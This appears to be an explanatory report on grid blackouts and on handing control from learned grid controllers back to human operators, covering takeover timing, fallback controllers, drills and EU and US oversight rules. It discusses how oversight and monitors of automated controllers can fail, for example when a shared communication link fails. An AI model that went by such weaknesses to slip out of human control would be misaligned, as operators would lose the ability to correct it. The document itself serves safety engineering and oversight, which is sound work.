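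Several recommendations would shift work from operators to automatic systems. Shunt reactors should switch automatically, and generators should respond to voltage by themselves wherever possible. Monitoring systems should detect oscillations, locate their source and trigger a response. Emergency schemes should react to fast changes in voltage as well as to low frequency.

A reactor can be switched automatically with a voltmeter, a threshold and a short delay, without machine learning. If the voltage rises by half a kilovolt per second, a device that waits five seconds connects the reactor after a rise of 2.5 kilovolts, whereas an operator who needs 25 seconds connects it after a rise of 12.5. Reactors that all respond to the same signal could overshoot and then switch back and forth. EPRI says automatic schemes need careful design but can work well. In Sweden in 2022, 35 devices switched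 in quick succession after a long fault and helped prevent a collapse. France uses automatic switching on about half of its equipment of this kind.

The experts also recommended that Spain keep to the 420-kilovolt limit, that plants change their output more smoothly, and that grid operators check that protection settings match the rules, all to give people and equipment more time to respond. The recommendations are voluntary, and the experts had no mandate to monitor whether anyone follows them.

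People still had to rebuild the grid. Portugal finished at 00:22 and Spain at about 04:00. Several attempts to restart regions from their own power plants failed, and other regions had to supply them. Telephone connections to power plants and local networks broke down, so the experts want independent communications that last at least 24 hours without outside power. They also want realistic restart tests every three years.

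### Chile, 25 February 2025

Two months earlier, Chile had lost almost its entire grid on a summer afternoon. The national grid coordinator traced the blackout to a double-circuit 500-kilovolt line that was carrying power from the north, where much of the country's solar generation is, to the centre. The line's differential protection compares the currents at the two ends over a communication link, and a large difference normally means current is escaping through a fault. After trouble with the communication equipment, the protection opened both circuits although there was no fault.

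The error removed two circuits at once, which N-1 security does not cover. This left the north with too much generation and the rest of the country with too little, and both parts collapsed. As in Spain, operators had no time to step in.

Better automation might have limited the damage. A study that the coordinator commissioned found that renewable plants with automatic power control would have reduced their output as the frequency rose. A defence plan against extreme events had been designed in 2020, and the study called the delay in introducing it "unjustifiable". It criticised companies, the coordinator and the regulator.

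People had to restore the grid, and a large transmission company lost remote data and control for many of its substations during the recovery. Its dispatchers had to rely on telephones and on staff at the sites, which slowed the work. Most customers had power again by the next morning.

The Chilean protection system responded to a communication problem as if it were a fault on the line. A learned controller and its monitor could fail in a similar way if both receive their measurements over one communication link. In Chile, a second form of protection that needs no link could have taken over. An operator who takes over a failed grid needs measurements and a means of switching that work without power from the grid.

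### Other inquiries published in 2026

Three weeks after the Iberian blackout, high voltage also blacked out North Macedonia. ENTSO-E (2026) found that the country's grid had been running above the 420-kilovolt limit. Protection systems then tripped every transformer between the 400- and 110-kilovolt networks, which cut off the lower-voltage network. This happened at night, when demand is low and lines are lightly loaded, so this kind of failure does not require a lot of solar power.

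A Dominican blackout on 11 November 2025 began when an operator who was isolating one line opened the switch of another that was carrying current, according to IEUASD, a university energy institute. The whole country lost power two minutes and four seconds later. After another blackout on 23 February 2026, the national coordinator stressed that protection and control had worked properly, Zol FM's *Informe sobre apagón del 23 de febrero confirma que protecciones funcionaron* reports. Much the same was true of the emergency schemes in Spain and Portugal, so the fact that a system worked as designed is little evidence that the design was adequate.

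The Czech blackout of 4 July 2025 comes closest to the overloads that learned grid controllers train on. According to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 Grid Incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), a broken wire disconnected a 400-kilovolt line, and an unexpected loss of generation then overloaded other lines within a couple of minutes. An overloaded 220-kilovolt line disconnected, the area's two remaining connections to the rest of the grid tripped, and the isolated area had far too little generation for load shedding to prevent a blackout. Switching or a change in generation might have relieved the overload in time, but a controller that decides every five minutes could easily have acted too late.

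## Design and test the handover to operators

An operator can take over a failing grid only if it stays within its limits while the operator finds out what is wrong and corrects it. FirstEnergy's operators had an hour for this in 2003, while the Spanish control room had 79 seconds in 2025. Designers can estimate in advance whether there will be enough time:

time to spare = time until the limit − (detect + notify + understand + decide + carry out)

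Detection starts when the problem begins, which may be well before an alarm sounds, and lasts until a program identifies the problem. Notification then lasts until an operator is looking at the call. The last step ends when the remedy takes effect, so it includes the minutes a power plant needs to change its output. If the result is negative, a fallback controller has to act first.

The table gives invented times, in minutes, for one line. In the slow rise, the line's loading is at ρ = 0.93 and rises by 0.01 every five minutes. In the sudden overload, a neighbouring line trips, the loading jumps to 1.08, and the relay will open in ten minutes. The last column covers the same overload after a fallback controller has split a substation and called the operator. The split lowers the loading to 0.95, and it then rises again by 0.01 every five minutes.

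| | Slow rise | Sudden overload | Sudden overload, fallback acts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the limit | 35 | 10 | 25 |
| Detect | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Notify | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Understand | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Decide | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Carry out | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Time to spare | 10 | −15 | 5 |

The operator can handle the slow rise alone but not the sudden overload. Even instant detection would not help with the overload, because the other four steps already take 20 minutes. The fallback gives the operator 25 minutes to remove the cause of the overload.

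Averages can make a handover look safer than it is. Suppose the four steps from notification onwards take 20 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. If the times follow a normal distribution, one handover in 20 takes longer than 28 minutes. A 28-minute handover would finish with only two minutes to spare in the slow rise, and three minutes too late after the fallback. To give the operator 30 minutes, the fallback would have to bring the loading down to 0.94. Its designers therefore need to know how long operators take, because the line could return to its limit before an operator is ready, even if the fallback clears the overload.

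### Why people take over badly after long monitoring

The ten minutes for understanding is the least certain number in the table. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave operators to do the rest and monitor the automation. But people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Operators' skills also fade without practice, even though they need more skill than before because the automation hands them the unusual cases.

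Bainbridge also noted that operators of manually run plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who is suddenly called to take over has to get that feel during the emergency.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris tested how well people take over when automation fails. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system whose role ranged from giving advice to deciding everything. Then the system failed and they had to continue alone. Those who had worked with full automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide. The loss was smaller for people who had taken some part in the decisions. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the main cause was the change from actively working on a problem to passively following it.

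*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2013) combined 18 experiments to compare degrees of automation. The degree of automation is how much of the work a machine does, from collecting information to carrying out an action. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The analysis summarised the experiments by statistical significance, so it is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

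The harm was most likely once automation began to select actions as well as analyse information. Even a controller that only recommends actions is selecting them. If it stops, the operator is formally in charge but may not have worked out a remedy unaided for months.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two experiments in which only the most automated aid made it harder for people to return to manual control, but people relied too much on all of the aids. Experiencing a failure changed people's behaviour more than a run of correct advice did, which is a reason to include wrong advice in training.

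Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in a complex workplace. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that researchers should study operators in realistic settings and draw design principles from what they observe. In their own experiments, licensed operators in a nuclear plant simulator did not show the predicted trade-off. A grid control room is more like that simulator than like a laboratory task, so the lumberjack effect may be weaker or absent there. But it would be rash to assume this when a grid company can measure the effect among its own operators.

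A handover test should time the takeover as well as measure how well operators understand the situation, because an operator may describe the grid correctly and still act too late. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate link between situation awareness and task performance.

### Working with AI recommendations

*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes how a dispatcher could work with an AI assistant on overloads. The dispatcher follows the grid in five-minute steps. The assistant flags a problem and recommends an action, with its predicted effect and a confidence level. The dispatcher can accept the action, ask for an explanation, or look for a different one by using a second program or running simulations manually.

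These choices take very different amounts of time. In the table above, the operator has four minutes to decide. If accepting takes one minute and simulating an alternative takes 12, an operator facing the slow rise could finish the simulation with two minutes to spare. After the fallback has acted, the simulation would take three minutes too long, so the operator could only accept a recommendation or guess. Designers who want operators to be able to refuse have to base their calculations on the time a refusal takes.

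The largest European project in this area is AI4REALNET, which runs until 31 March 2027 according to AIODP's *AI4REALNET*. Its platform connects learned agents and an alarm function to an operator interface, with Grid2Op as the simulated grid (AI4REALNET, 2026). CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, reports demonstrations for power grids, railways and air traffic. The interface shows recommendations next to indicators of how robust and explainable they are. The demonstrations show that one design can serve three kinds of control room, but a handover depends on how fast operators recover when the recommendations stop, which demonstrations don't measure.

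Air traffic control already has a standard for such tests because human controllers must pass regulated assessments. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) applies a similar framework to AI agents. A good result would show that an agent can do the work, but the handover needs a separate test with the agent and the human controller together.

A prototype by Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, comes closer to a grid operator's daily work. Their learned controller had won the 2022 grid competition. They turned it into an adviser with a setting that lets operators choose between switching and changing generator output, which is more expensive. They tested it on about 245 simulated days that had overloads, with no operator involved:

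| Plan | Overloads remaining | Switching, relative to switching alone | Changes in generation, relative to generation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Generation alone | 0.68% | 0% | 100% |
| Even mix | 0.39% | 57% | 20% |
| Switching alone | 5.2% | 100% | 0% |

The mixed plan removed more overloads than either method alone and needed only a fifth of the changes in generation. An operator who sees several such plans can choose one that suits the day's conditions.

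Fuxjäger and colleagues then kept the switching plans but changed the wind, either raising or lowering it by 10 per cent everywhere or moving a quarter of it from one half of the grid to the other. More than 75 per cent of the switching actions still did better than doing nothing, but a small share did far worse, with overloads that could have been disastrous on a real grid. A recommendation should therefore also show what would happen if the forecast were wrong, particularly during a handover, when the forecast may already have failed.

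These grid tools all run on simulated networks, so they don't show that any grid operator lets a learned controller switch lines by itself. Fuxjäger and colleagues consider theirs still a long way from a real control room. Infrastructure companies do use machine learning for narrower tasks. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, lists established and potential uses. These include small models in local controllers that detect anomalies or balance loads, and other models that predict when equipment needs maintenance or recommend actions to operators. Manufacturers are also building models into their devices, such as ones that predict how a grid's frequency will move. Google's cooling plants are a better documented case of closed-loop control than anything on a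 power grid.

### What the handover message should contain

The operator needs to know what failed and where, how much time is left, what the automation has already done, which commands are still pending, what the options are, and who is in control. For the sudden overload in the first table, with invented names, the message could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| What failed | Line Ash–Birch tripped at 14:32, cause unknown |
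| Where | Line Ash–Cedar took over its power; loading was 1.08, is now 0.95 and rising |
| Time left | Ash–Cedar reaches its limit at 14:59 |
| Already done | The fallback controller split substation Cedar at 14:34 |
| Pending | The learned controller's plan to restore substation Dale at 14:40 is on hold |
| Option 1 | Reduce output at the Elm power plant by 80 megawatts: loading 0.88, or 0.91 with 10% less wind; takes 5 minutes |
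| Option 2 | Split substation Fern: loading 0.84, or 1.03 with 10% less wind; takes 1 minute |
| Option 3 | Do nothing: limit reached at 14:59 |
| In control | The fallback controller, until an operator confirms; without an answer by 14:53, it carries out option 1 |

The message gives the deadline as a clock time because "25 minutes left" becomes wrong while the call waits in a queue. The program should calculate the deadline from the lower of the trip settings at the two ends of the line, which E.ON Netz's dispatchers failed to take into account in 2006. If the program doesn't have a neighbour's setting, it should flag this in the message.

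Option 2 has the best forecast, but it would overload the line if the wind dropped, so a program that ranked the options by forecast alone would put the more dangerous one first. If nobody answers, option 1 starts by default at 14:53, which leaves the five minutes it needs and a small margin.

Mussi, Metelli and colleagues call for well-defined roles for people and AI, and this matters most in the last field. Two pilots use a short spoken exchange to settle who is flying, and a control room needs something equally clear. The fallback controller should keep control until the operator confirms, because a message on a screen doesn't prove that anyone has read it. Once the operator confirms, the system should cancel the learned controller's pending commands. Otherwise the restoration of substation Dale could go ahead six minutes later and undo the operator's work.

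An operator may also want to take over only part of the grid. The confirmation then has to list the substations it covers, and the fallback controller has to treat the operator's settings there as fixed.

### Drills and pass marks

The times in the first table are invented, and only drills can replace them with measured ones. Operators should know that drills happen but not when, because someone who expects a call has already begun to study the grid. The best time for a drill is late in a quiet shift, after the controller has run for hours without help.

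A drill should never disable alarms on the live grid. The operator can work with a simulated copy of the grid at a separate desk while a colleague looks after the real one. As with the tests of the fallback, the simulated grid should start in a layout that the learned controller created.

| Drill | What happens | Suggested pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced handover | The learned controller stops and calls the operator | The operator's remedy takes effect before the limit |
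| Loss of alarms | Alarms stop arriving, but everything else works | A separate device warns the operators within two minutes, and they start checking measurements by hand within five |
| Several calls at once | Every controller that shares a data source calls in the same minute | Operators take the most urgent call first, and no deadline passes without a response from an operator or the fallback |
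| No answer | The operator does not respond | The fallback's default action takes effect before the limit in every run, and a second person receives the call |
| Late answer | The operator confirms just as the default action starts | The grid never receives conflicting commands |
| Wrong suggestion | The first option would overload another line | The operator rejects it in at least nine drills out of ten |
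| Stop command | The operator stops the learned controller partway through a series of switches | The fallback takes control within the delay that its switching rule assumes |

These pass marks are proposals, and a company should adjust them to its own grid. The two-minute limit for lost alarms would be far too long on a grid whose relays allow 20 seconds, but in Ohio 88 minutes passed before an operator told the computer staff that nothing was updating.

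If 20 handover drills in a row succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one in 20 handovers fail, a company needs 59 successes in a row, which would take about two and a half years at two drills a month. It can shorten this by adding simulator sessions or pooling results from similar control rooms. Drills that simulate an operator not answering need no operator, so engineers can run thousands of them overnight.

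The same drills can show whether the lumberjack effect occurs in a given control room. One group of operators works with the learned controller for a month and another works without it, then both handle the same faults without assistance. If the first group is slower, the calculation should include the difference. The company can then try to reduce it, perhaps by turning off recommendations on some shifts, and repeat the comparison.

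### What the European rules require

The EU's AI Act has strict rules for "high-risk" systems, which can include safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure. These rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them and changed some definitions:

| Date | What happens |
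|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments enter into force |
| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk rules start to apply to critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | They start to apply to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A critical infrastructure system in service before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, unless public authorities are meant to use it. Whether a learned controller stays exempt will depend largely on whether retraining counts as a significant change.

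*Article 14*, the European Commission's human oversight rule, covers much of what a handover needs. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, and disregard or reverse its output. The system must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must be able to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure.

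That last requirement suits a train better than a power grid, which has no state that stays safe for long. If the button only switches off the learned controller, the program halts safely, but the grid may be left unsafe. The sensible reading is that the button should start the fallback controller, though Article 14 doesn't mention one. Under Article 15, developers may make a system robust through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but they don't have to. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

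None of this establishes how quickly an operator must be able to take over. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or to test whether overseers recognise their own automation bias. The drill with a wrong suggestion is one possible test.

It is also uncertain whether a given grid controller counts as high-risk. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, a controller is high-risk only if it is a safety component, serves one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and is used by an officially designated critical entity. The same controller could therefore be high-risk at one company and not at another. The amended Act excludes systems used solely for optimisation, efficiency or convenience,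 but includes any whose failure would endanger health and safety.

Examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* show how difficult it is to decide whether a system is high-risk. A system that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, while one that only analyses traffic is not. For electricity, a program that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability is high-risk, but one that detects anomalies for an operator to check is not. These could easily be the same program. None of the electricity examples is a controller that switches lines by itself, but the traffic-light example suggests that such a controller would be high-risk if its failure could endanger people.

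The Commission also leaves out tools that warn a control centre of possible outages, partly because a false warning causes no outage. But this reason does not apply to missed warnings. In Ohio, when an alarm system failed, operators took its silence to mean that nothing was wrong. Operators who have come to trust a learned warning tool could make the same mistake.

### Guidance in North America and elsewhere

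The guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary but more specific about fallbacks. It recommends that infrastructure companies set thresholds for returning to non-AI control and ensure that any process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual operation. Incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. Logs should record the AI's decisions under a separate identity, so that investigators can tell its commands from an operator's.

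The agencies advise companies to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants. To counter the loss of manual skills, they suggest training staff to check an AI's output against other sensors or what they can see and hear themselves.

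The guidance gives no response times or pass marks. Its advice to keep a human in the loop works only where the calculation shows there is time to spare. In the last 79 seconds in Spain, waiting for a person to approve each command would have prevented any useful action. For events that fast, people have to approve the fallback's rules in advance.

In North America, NERC has published a white paper on machine learning in real-time grid operations, but its binding requirements are in its reliability standards. These require certified operators in the control room and a yearly test of the plan for losing the main control centre. That test would be a good occasion to practise losing the learned controller as well. The standards also require an assessment of the grid's condition at least every 30 minutes, and a learned controller on a five-minute cycle could send six commands between assessments.
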